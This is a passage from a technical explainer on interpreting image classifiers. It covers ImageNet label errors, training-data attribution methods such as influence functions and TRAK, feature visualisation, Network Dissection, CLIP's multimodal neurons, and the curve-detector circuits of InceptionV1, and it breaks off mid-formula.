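Classifiers often gave the ImageNet label even when a picture showed objects from several classes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that 87 per cent of the pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, which has its own class, and 78 per cent show a keyboard. A classifier that recognised every object in these pictures and named one at random would match the ImageNet label 30 per cent of the time, but two of the best networks of 2020 matched it 71 per cent of the time.

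The networks must have learned how pictures found by searching for "desktop computer" differ from pictures found by searching for "monitor". Suppose a network labels a photograph of a desk "desktop computer" and the test counts this as correct. The desk has both a computer and a monitor, and "monitor" would have counted as an error only because the photograph was found by searching for "desktop computer". Tsipras and colleagues suspect something similar with the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Its pictures often show a military uniform more prominently than the helmet, but most pictures of military uniforms have no such helmet, so a network can do well by answering "pickelhaube" when both appear.

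Other labels are plainly wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) flagged suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets with an algorithm and had people check them. On average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in each set were wrong, although correcting them did not change how the models ranked. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They judge about 12 per cent of the original labels incorrect, including those of the 3.8 per cent of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The researchers traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder.

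The contest's organisers had found only five wrong labels among 1,500. They were probably checking whether the named object was present, which is an easier test to pass than whether the label is the best of 1,000. The share of pictures with several objects also depends on the rules for counting them. Volkov and colleagues put it at 33.3 per cent, while earlier studies had found between 11 and 22 per cent. The team first asked annotators to mark every object they could find, but stopped because the result depended on how hard each person looked.

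These studies mostly examine test images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites a check of the training images in which a network's predictions agreed with about 90 per cent of the labels. Many of the other labels may be acceptable too, but some must be wrong, and a network that reaches 99.5 per cent accuracy on its training images has learned most of the wrong ones as well.

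### Training with and without an image

A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising it, since nothing in the other images supports it. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang turned this into a measurement in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020):

memorisation of image i = P(label i given, trained with i) − P(label i given, trained without i)

Training is partly random, so the probabilities are taken across training runs. If 95 per cent of the networks trained with a certain picture label it as the dataset does, and 30 per cent of those trained without it do, the score is 0.65. A typical picture of a husky scores near zero, because a network can learn to label it correctly from the other husky pictures.

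Retraining a network without each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images in turn would take far too long, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 ResNet-50 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the images. For every image, about 1,400 networks had been trained on it and 600 had not, so the same networks could be used to score all the images. Many images had high scores, including both unusual and mislabelled ones. Leaving out these memorised images lowered test accuracy more than leaving out the same number at random.

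Memorisation therefore helps classifiers somewhat. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to the many rare cases among photographs, such as an odd view of a common object. A single training image may be the only one that helps a classifier label a similar test image. They found such pairs by calculating how much each training image raised the chance of a correct label on each test image.

Leaving out one of two nearly identical training photographs may change nothing, so both appear unimportant. Covering one of two huskies in a picture has the same problem.

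### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training image without training again. Statisticians had used them for decades when Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the formula as

influence of image i = gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The rightmost factor, gᵢ, lists the slopes of the loss on training image i, one for each weight, which show how that image pushes the weights during training. H, the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the total training loss change as the weights move. Multiplying gᵢ by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how far the weights would shift if the image were removed. The estimated shift is small for a weight that can't move without sharply raising the loss on many other images. The remaining factor, g, lists how much the result of interest, such as the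 wolf logit for one photograph, changes with each weight, and the product adds up the effects of all the shifts on that result.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w whatever the input, with a loss of ½(w − y)² for each training value y. If the values are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, training sets w to their average, 2. For the 6, gᵢ = 2 − 6 = −4. Each value adds 1 to H, so H = 5, and g = 1 because the output is w itself. The influence is 1 × ⅕ × (−4) = −0.8. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 6 would lower the output from 2 to 1.2, while the true new average is 1. With thousands of values, the error would be negligible.

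In a deep network such as ResNet-50, which has 25 million weights, H has about 600 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it. The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley and that removing an image shifts the bottom only slightly. Training usually stops before a deep network reaches the bottom, and a new run may end in a different valley.

Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi compared the estimates with actual retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and their quality varied with the test image and the penalty on large weights. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the formula approximates what happens when the finished network unlearns one image while its weights and other predictions stay close to what they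 were, rather than what happens when the network is retrained from the start.

### Datamodels and TRAK

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues went back to retraining in 2022 and removed many images at once. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, their datamodels come from training many networks on random subsets of the training images and fitting a formula to the output for one test image:

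output ≈ b + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ

This is LIME's formula with training images in place of patches, so sᵢ is 1 if training image i was in the subset, and θᵢ is that image's score. Like LIME, it misses the effect of two images that matter only together. It also requires training a great many networks, because there are 50,000 scores to estimate for each CIFAR-10 test image.

TRAK, from 2023, needs only a few trained networks. It treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights near their final values, which makes the effect of leaving out an image much easier to calculate. It then multiplies each image's list of slopes by a random matrix to shorten it. This roughly preserves how similar the lists are to one another. If each shortened list has 4,000 numbers, the matrix to invert has 16 million entries instead of 600 trillion. Finally, TRAK averages the scores over several trained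 networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the results as comparable in quality to those of datamodels, with much less computation. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influences small and large models in consistent ways, so a smaller network might be enough for the estimates.

### Checking the scores

To check such scores, researchers pick random subsets of the training images and train networks on them. For each subset, they add up the scores of its images to predict the network's output on a test image. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test images. A perfect method would score 1 if training involved no randomness.

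But it does involve chance, and more than one might expect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained small ResNets repeatedly on the same subsets of CIFAR-10, changing only random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the images. For a typical test image, the variance from these choices was 3.4 times the variance from using different subsets. Averaging the outputs of R networks for each subset reduces the problem, but the measured correlation is still too low:

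measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + 3.4/R)

Even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one network per subset and 0.77 with the usual five, so earlier scores on CIFAR-10 may have made the methods look worse than they were. Vary and colleagues estimate the chance variation from as few as two networks per subset and correct for it.

The check also provides little information about single images. If each subset contained half of the 50,000 images and all the images had effects of about the same size, one image's effect would be so small that measuring it directly would take tens of thousands of retrained networks. Only unusually influential images, such as near-copies of the test image, have effects large enough to detect easily.

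Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom avoided the chance variation with a method called MAGIC, published in 2025. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the images, then follows the slopes backwards through the entire training run to find how the final output would change if each training image counted slightly more or less. In their tests it predicted the effect of removing a small share of the images almost perfectly. However, its scores apply only to one training run. Datamodels estimate the average effect across many runs, so the two methods can give different scores for the same photograph and both be correct. MAGIC's scores are better suited to explaining why a particular classifier gave the label "wolf", and the average is more useful for deciding which photographs to remove from a collection.

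### From training images to a label

Suppose that 200 training photographs of wolves in winter have high scores for the classifier's decision to label a husky on snow "wolf", and that retraining several times without them lowers the wolf logit and changes the label to "husky". This is evidence that the photographs helped cause the wrong label, because removing them changed it. It also suggests a repair, such as adding photographs of huskies on snow. A heat map of the husky picture could not have provided this evidence or suggested the repair.

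The 200 photographs may share pale light, bare trees and thick winter coats as well as snow, and the scores would be the same whichever of these the network had picked up. The scores also don't show whether the network has a neuron for snow or spreads the evidence over hundreds of neurons that also respond to clouds and white walls. The photographs shaped the weights during training, but the classifier uses only the weights to label a new picture.

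## 2017 to 2021: what single neurons respond to

To find out what a single neuron in a classifier responds to, such as snow, researchers can collect the real pictures that activate it most, or make an artificial picture that activates it.

### Collecting pictures and making them

A program runs many photographs through the network, records a neuron's response to each and keeps the few that produce the strongest responses. If the top nine all show dogs, the neuron may respond to dogs, or to something else the pictures share, such as fur, wet noses or lawns.

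An artificial picture can leave out whatever merely accompanies the cause. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed making one in 2009 by solving an optimisation problem, which Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, write roughly as

x* = the image x with the largest h(x), among all images with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the neuron's response and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the pixel values. Without a limit on size, the program could often raise the response just by increasing the contrast. The search starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that increases h(x). In a network trained on handwritten digits, the pictures for neurons in early layers showed lines and curves in particular places, and those for neurons in late layers showed whole digits.

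In networks trained on photographs, the same search produces noise that excites the neuron strongly. This is unsurprising, since Szegedy and colleagues used nearly the same search to find adversarial examples, but aimed for a wrong label instead of a neuron's response. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) says the cause of the noise is not fully understood, but attributes it partly to filters that move several pixels at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, every other pixel in a row lies under two filter positions and the rest lie under one. The chain rule adds up the slopes from all the positions that cover a pixel, so neighbouring pixels tend to get unequal corrections, which build up into a checkerboard.

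Most remedies change what the program maximises:

average over random shifts t of h(t(x)) − λ × R(x)

R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty for unnatural pictures, and λ sets its weight. In 2015 Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also real edges. In the same year Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google added jitter, which moves the picture by a few random pixels before each step. Noise that excites the neuron only in one exact position no longer does so after a shift, while a dog's ear still does. Other researchers restricted the search to pictures from a network trained to generate realistic images. The results look like photographs, but nobody can be sure which details come from the neuron and which from the generator.

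Olah and colleagues combined jitter with small rotations and changes of size. They also represented each picture as a sum of coarse and fine waves and made the fine ones change more slowly. This gave clear pictures after 2,560 steps, and they published one for every neuron in InceptionV1. Google Research's blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

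A single artificial picture can also mislead about what a neuron responds to. For neuron 143 in mixed4a, the search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several different pictures, some had no eyes, and the feature they mostly shared was fur. The photographs that excited the neuron also had a fur-like look in common, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. A few neurons responded to things with no such common theme, including one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

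### Measuring the match with a concept

Judging pictures by eye is slow and subjective. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated it with a collection of images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials and labelled whole pictures by texture or scene, and a program had named the colour of every pixel. It covered 1,197 concepts. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5 per cent of positions across all the images where it responded most strongly, then measured how well this area matched each concept:

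IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a neuron's marked areas cover 300 pixels, lamps cover 200, and 100 pixels belong to both. Then 400 pixels belong to at least one, and the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. If the two areas are equally large, only about 8 per cent of the neuron's area lies on the concept. That is still far more than chance, since two random areas that each cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels would share about 0.5 per cent of their area. IoU also limits the scores for concepts that cover many pixels. If sky fills a tenth of all pixels, a neuron that responds only to sky can score at most about 0.05, because its marked area covers only 0.5 per cent of them.

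In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, 99 of 256 neurons passed the test for matching a concept, and together they matched 61 concepts, according to MIT CSAIL's results page. In Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, raters accepted human-written descriptions for more of the neurons, 194 of the 256. For those 194, they judged 71 per cent of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91 per cent of the human ones. Some neurons presumably respond to things people can name that were not on the list of concepts.

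Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random mixtures of neurons seemed as meaningful as single ones. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the layer, which replaces each neuron's response with a mixture of all 256. With two neurons a and b, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

Rotating a layer's responses replaces each neuron's response with a mixture of several. If neuron a responds to lamps and neuron b to grass, one mixture of their responses is high for both. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it, but it cut the number of different concepts with a detector by 80 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers of such a network, which reached 51.7 per cent accuracy on the rotated responses and 51.9 per cent on the original ones.

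Single neurons in these networks are therefore easier to interpret, on average, than mixtures of neurons, though accuracy alone does not require this. A common explanation is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so training affects neurons differently from mixtures. Olah and colleagues found that random mixtures often looked meaningful too, but less often than single neurons.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

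The neurons described so far respond to how things look. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neurons in CLIP that respond to one subject in several forms. The best known responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. OpenAI compared it to a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

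Feucht finds the comparison a little odd. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, so its training directly rewarded connecting a thing's appearance with its name. Also, one of the scientists behind the brain study has since come to doubt that line of work.

CLIP's ability to read makes it easy to fool. When someone put a paper note with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP labelled the apple "iPod", as The Decoder reported. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also shows a meerkat with "iPod" written across the picture eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. It labelled a poodle "piggy bank" when the picture had dollar signs drawn over it. The dollar signs also excited a neuron that responds to piggy banks and other signs of money.

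These attacks show that CLIP uses text in pictures, but they are weaker evidence about any one neuron, because writing on a picture changes the responses of many neurons at once. The errors also depend on the list of descriptions CLIP chooses from. The list included "apple" and "iPod" but not "an apple with a note that says iPod", and better-worded descriptions prevented many of these errors.

OpenAI's researchers also looked for a neuron for San Francisco and found none, although CLIP often recognised the city, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, in their own photographs. The information must be in the network in some other form, so a list of what every neuron responds to would still leave out some of what CLIP can recognise.

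### Asking people to predict the response

Someone who knows what a neuron responds to should be able to predict its response to a new picture. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested this in 2020 with neurons from InceptionV1. Participants saw pictures that excited a neuron strongly and pictures that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing artificial pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method, and 92 per cent of the time after seeing real photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline.

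Both scores are high, but the task is fairly easy. One of the new photographs excites the neuron strongly and the other hardly at all, so a vague idea such as "something furry" is often enough. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participants with a program that compares pictures. Its accuracy fell when the two photographs had less extreme effects on the neuron.

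In 2021 Roland Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder task, which comes closer to testing whether people know what causes a neuron's response. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different patch covered, and chose the copy that would excite the neuron more. They were right 60 per cent of the time without example pictures and only 67 per cent with artificial ones. Real pictures helped about as much.

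In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues returned to the easier task to compare nine networks. Participants saw nine strongly exciting and nine weakly exciting examples for each of 767 neurons, and gave more than 130,000 answers. Neurons were no easier to predict in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. None of the nine networks did better than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent designs seemed to do worse. As in Borowski and colleagues' test, artificial pictures helped people less than real ones.

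### Artificial pictures that hide the truth

Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that an artificial picture can be completely wrong about a neuron. They built networks in which the search produces any pattern they choose, while the neuron's response to photographs stays the same. In simplified form, the trick is

output = ReLU(F − kC) + ReLU(D − k(1 − C))

F is the real neuron's response, D is the response of a decoy, and k is a number larger than either response can reach. C is the output of a small classifier that gives 0 for photographs and 1 for artificial pictures, which are easy to tell apart because they look very different. A photograph makes the second term zero, so the output is F, and an artificial picture makes the first term zero, so the output is D. The search starts from noise, where C is 1, so it finds only what excites the decoy.

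Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a decoy, but Geirhos and colleagues found that even unmodified networks process artificial pictures very differently from photographs. They also proved that the method can be reliable only for a very limited set of functions, which excludes neural networks in general. An artificial picture is therefore best treated as a guess about what a neuron responds to, to be tested on photographs, as Olah and colleagues did with the fur neuron.

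### Whether selective neurons matter to the label

A neuron could respond to beds and nothing else without affecting any label. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues measured how selective neurons are:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average response to the class it responds to most strongly, and b is its average response to all the others, so averages of 9 and 1 give 0.8. When they silenced neurons one at a time, silencing the most selective ones reduced overall accuracy no more than silencing the rest. They warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading.

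Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result but looked at each class separately. Silencing a neuron that responded to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Such falls have little effect on overall accuracy because a 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Silencing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Silencing more selective neurons tended to cause larger falls in the worst-hit class.

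Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, silenced groups of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG network. They used training images to rank the neurons by how much each one mattered for telling ski resorts from other places, then used new images to measure the effects of silencing them.

| Neurons silenced | Ski resorts against other places | All 365 classes |
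|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The four most important neurons matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, and silencing those four lowered the ski-resort score to 64.0 per cent. Scores for the other classes also fell when their most important neurons were silenced. Neurons important to many classes matched concepts better than neurons important to one class or none.

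A neuron can matter to the label and still be a poor detector. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that neurons Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors missed many of those objects and responded to many other things. One neuron in Bau and colleagues' network distinguished ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other 998 with 85.6 per cent accuracy when both groups counted equally. If misses and false alarms occurred at the same rate, it would pick out about 86 of the 100 aeroplanes among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, along with nearly 7,200 pictures of other things. Later layers can usefully combine its response with other evidence, but calling it an aeroplane detector overstates its accuracy.

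Bau and colleagues also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a ski resort until the network labelled it "bedroom". Neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, and neurons for beds, heads and sofas responded in places where the picture showed none of these. Across 1,000 images altered this way, the neurons whose responses changed most were those that mattered most to the old and new labels.

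## 2020 to 2024: curve detectors, a mechanism worked out in detail

Silencing a neuron can show that it matters to a label, but not how the network computes the neuron's response. In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to work this out from the network's weights, and Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI extended the work, mostly on InceptionV1. They called it the Circuits project and began publishing it in 2020 as a series of short articles in the journal Distill. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which Distill considered a large number but "still on a scale that a group effort could attack".

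Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the three claims behind the project:

1. The basic units of a network are meaningful features. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and often to a single neuron.
2. Weights connect these features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks.

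They deliberately made the claims stronger than their evidence supported. They were following the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. The first two are still familiar, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

Many researchers doubted even the first claim, partly because classifiers had turned out to rely on texture and on patterns that people can't see. The OpenAI team chose curves as a test case. Nearly everyone accepts that a network's first layer detects edges, while detectors for heads or cars are more controversial. Curve detectors fall in between. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons that respond to them are close enough to the pixels that a person can follow every connection back to the image.

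### What the curve neurons respond to

Ten of the 480 neurons in the layer mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves at one angle and gradually less as the curve turns away from that angle. The team studied neuron 379 most closely. Its value before ReLU averages about −200, and its output is above zero at only 11 per cent of positions. Strong responses are much rarer than weak ones. If one response in ten exceeds a certain value, about one in a hundred exceeds twice that value.

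Many of the photographs that excite neuron 379 most strongly show clocks. To test whether the neuron was responding to the clocks or to the curves in them, the team generated artificial pictures that excite it as strongly as possible. The pictures always showed a curve at the expected angle, even when the program rewarded variety among them. If the neuron responded equally well to something unrelated, some of the pictures should have shown it. But these pictures show only what excites the neuron most, and Geirhos and colleagues later showed that they can mislead about how a neuron responds to photographs.

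The neuron might also have a second function that shows up only in its weaker responses. To check, Cammarata took more than 800 pieces of photographs, with equal numbers from each range of responses, from strongly negative to strongly positive. He sorted them by hand without seeing the neuron's responses. The strongest responses came from good curves, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat, broken or slightly turned. Responses near zero mostly came from straight lines or pictures without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's own angle.

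Weak responses are so common that together they could still contribute more to a neuron's output than strong ones. If a neuron's response is 500 at 1 per cent of positions and 50 at another 10 per cent, each group contributes 5 to the average response. By this measure, good and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of neuron 379's output, so nearly half came from pictures that Cammarata had not sorted as curves.

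The team suspected that he had missed faint curves, because he had begun to see afterimages from looking at so many curves. To find what had activated the neuron, they multiplied each earlier neuron's response by its weight. These products add up to the neuron's value before ReLU, apart from a constant and one intermediate ReLU that the team ignored. Pictures made from the products showed subtle curves in many of the disputed images. However, the earlier neurons themselves respond mostly to lines and curves, so such pictures would probably look curved anyway, which makes the 55 per cent the safer figure.

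Drawings are better evidence because they leave out everything that accompanies curves in photographs. The team drew curves with chosen angles and radii and found that some excited a neuron by 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference, which rules out a response to the colours or textures of round objects. They also drew corners made of two straight lines. A corner excited the neuron somewhat if one of its lines ran along the neuron's curve, and more if its overall shape resembled the curve. The response kept rising as they rounded the corner step by step.

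Some barely visible changes in the angle or radius of the drawn curves moved the response by several standard deviations, so even a neuron whose function is well understood can be very sensitive to small changes. The team found the same sensitivity in edge detectors in the network's second layer.

To test whether ten neurons that respond to curves at different angles were detecting the curves themselves, rather than ten kinds of object such as wheels, cups and arches, the team rotated a photograph that excited one of them. As that neuron's response faded, the response of the neuron for the next angle rose, as expected if they all detect curves. In the following layer, mixed4a, the team found a neuron that at first looked like another curve detector, for curves facing upwards, but it also responded at two other angles. The photographs that excited it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from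 an angle, so "tilted circle detector" describes it better.

The curve neurons respond slightly more if short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, and it is still unclear why. Clock faces and spoked wheels have such lines, so the extra response might be useful. It might also be a side effect of how the network detects curves.

### How the weights build a curve

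In the first layer, many filters come in pairs with opposite signs, so one responds to edges that are brighter on the right and the other to edges that are brighter on the left. Neurons in the second layer add up such pairs, so they respond to an edge at a certain angle whichever side is brighter. The third layer combines edges into short lines and tiny curves. The next layer, mixed3a, has detectors for longer lines and early versions of the curve detectors, and mixed3b combines these into the ten full curve detectors.

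The last of these steps is the easiest to read from the weights. A full curve detector has a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each early curve detector, with one weight for each relative position. The early detector excites the full one from positions with positive weights and inhibits it from positions with negative weights. When the two detectors respond to curves at the same angle, the positive weights form a curve at that angle, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. The full detector therefore responds when the image has a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc.

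If the early detector responds to curves facing the opposite way, the weights along the arc are negative. These weights help distinguish an arch from a bowl. Both are level in the middle, so a short piece of one is easily mistaken for a piece of the other. The early detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but the full detectors do not. Inhibition from opposed curves would explain the difference.

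The grids for detectors at other angles look like rotated copies of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance and write it as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

W(a → b) is the weight from neuron a to neuron b, and T rotates both neurons and their positions by the same angle. For example, the weight from a detector for part of an arch to a detector for the full arch is about the same size as the weight between the detectors for those shapes turned by 90 degrees. Someone who understands one curve detector therefore understands most of the other nine. InceptionV1 learned these rotated copies in training. Its designers only made it use the same filters at every position.

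As a check, the team trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies. Its accuracy was very low because nobody had tuned it, but it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors and several other families of neurons, even though the constraint did not require any neuron to respond to curves.

### Writing the weights by hand

Anyone who knows how a curve detector works should be able to build one without training. Here is a very small version that detects an arch. Its inputs are three line detectors, each reporting whether its kind of line appears in the left, middle or right part of a small area:

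```
                  left   middle   right
rising line        +1       0      -1
flat line           0      +1       0
falling line       -1       0      +1
```

The detector adds up the weights of the lines present, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right, so the detector outputs 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. The table compares this output with those for other shapes.

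| Shape | Sum of weights | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | 3 | 2 |
| Shallow arch, with its sides detected at half strength | 2 | 1 |
| Corner pointing upwards, with no line detected at its tip | 2 | 1 |
| Straight flat line | 1 | 0 |
| Straight rising line | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | −1 | 0 |

The order is similar to that of the real neurons. They respond most to full curves, less to flat curves and corners, and have their most negative values for opposed curves. Turning the detector upside down produces a bowl detector, with the left and right columns swapped and the angles of the lines unchanged. A short program could fill in the weights for any number of angles in the same way.

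In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors. He worked from his understanding of the circuit in InceptionV1 instead of copying its trained weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handwritten detectors with InceptionV1's own on drawn curves, and the two sets responded similarly across a range of radii and angles. The handwritten detectors handled changes of colour and texture less well.

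The handwritten detector, built only from the readable pattern of aligned and opposed curves, succeeded on drawings, so that pattern is enough to detect a plain curve. The earlier tests could not show this. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, including many small ones whose purpose nobody knows, and detection might have depended mainly on those. The small weights may still help with colour and texture, where the handwritten version was weaker.

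The researchers also replaced the learned curve neurons in InceptionV1 with the handwritten ones. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems by Neel Nanda, who mainly studies language models, this "(mostly)" recovered the network's original performance. Nanda gives no figure, and even a figure would be hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy the network loses when the curve neurons are silenced, because if it loses little, almost any replacement would look good. Nanda lists two open problems: adding colour to the handwritten detectors, and testing the theory by causal scrubbing, a method that replaces activity the theory implies is irrelevant and checks whether the output stays the same.

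If these neurons detect curves, later neurons should also use them to detect curved shapes. In InceptionV1 they feed neurons that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. A circle detector combines curve detectors arranged around a centre, each covering its own part of the rim. When the same detectors face outwards, they form what the team calls an evolute detector.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) tested whether a circle detector combines separate parts in this way by removing weights while preserving the neuron's response to chosen pictures. The weights needed for arcs at different angles were largely separate, while arcs of different sizes at the same angle shared theirs. Pruning does not create such separations by itself, since both halves needed the same weights when the researchers divided another neuron's pictures at random.

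### The gaps between the ten detectors

The ten curve detectors don't cover every angle equally. They leave two wide gaps and some smaller ones. The OpenAI team thought that "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two very different angles, helped to fill these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for curve detectors spread over several neurons. She trained a sparse autoencoder, with eight times as many features as there are neurons, on the part of mixed3b that uses 5 × 5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. She tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves that the OpenAI team used. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at angles between those the known neurons detect.

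Gorton also examined a double curve neuron, number 359. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. She suspected the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones became stronger, as one would expect if the neuron combined two separate features. However, a stronger penalty might also push the autoencoder towards simple features whether or not the network uses them. Gorton calls the paper "a very early report". She believes her examples reflect a general trend but does not try to show this systematically.

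If the missing detectors are real, the neuron-by-neuron description of the curve family was incomplete, even though it described each of the ten neurons correctly. The number of curve detectors also becomes less clear. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network represents curves as a single continuous family, and that both the ten neurons and Gorton's features respond to different parts of it.

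A simple case shows how this could work. Let θ be the angle of a curve in the image, and suppose that a neuron tuned to the angle φ has the response

cos(θ − φ) = cos φ × cos θ + sin φ × sin θ

The two numbers cos θ and sin θ then determine the responses of all ten neurons. As the curve rotates, the point (cos θ, sin θ) moves around a circle, and each neuron responds most at one position on it. The number ten is arbitrary, and a feature whose preferred angle lies between those of two neighboring neurons is another point on the same circle. The responses of real curve neurons cover a narrower range of angles than a cosine does, so describing them also requires higher-frequency waves such as cos 2θ. Fel and colleagues report such waves in InceptionV1.

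They found the family with a method that sorts directions into small groups and allows only a few groups to be active at once. The method is designed to find circles and other continuous shapes, so finding one with it is weaker evidence than it may seem. But in artificial data with known shapes, its groups recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The new description changes what counts as the feature, from a curve at one angle to the curve's angle itself, but leaves the responses and weights of the ten neurons as they were.

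### A feature nobody had predicted

People expect a vision system to detect curves, and biologists had already found curve detectors in animals. This raises the worry that researchers can recognise only features they already have in mind. In response, the team pointed to a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or coarse patterns on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that nobody on the team would have expected them.

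Many of the photographs that excited one of these neurons showed a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the small feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed brushed metal next to a shiny screen, or the text of a watermark, so the neuron does not respond only at the edges of objects. The team drew pictures with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the angle of the border and the difference between the patterns. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full circle.

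The weights again show how the neurons work. Most of the strong inputs come from two groups of earlier neurons, one responding to fine textures and one to coarse textures, whatever their angle. The same two groups feed all fifteen detectors. In simplified form, a detector computes

response = ReLU( sum over positions p of s(p) × (H(p) − L(p)) )

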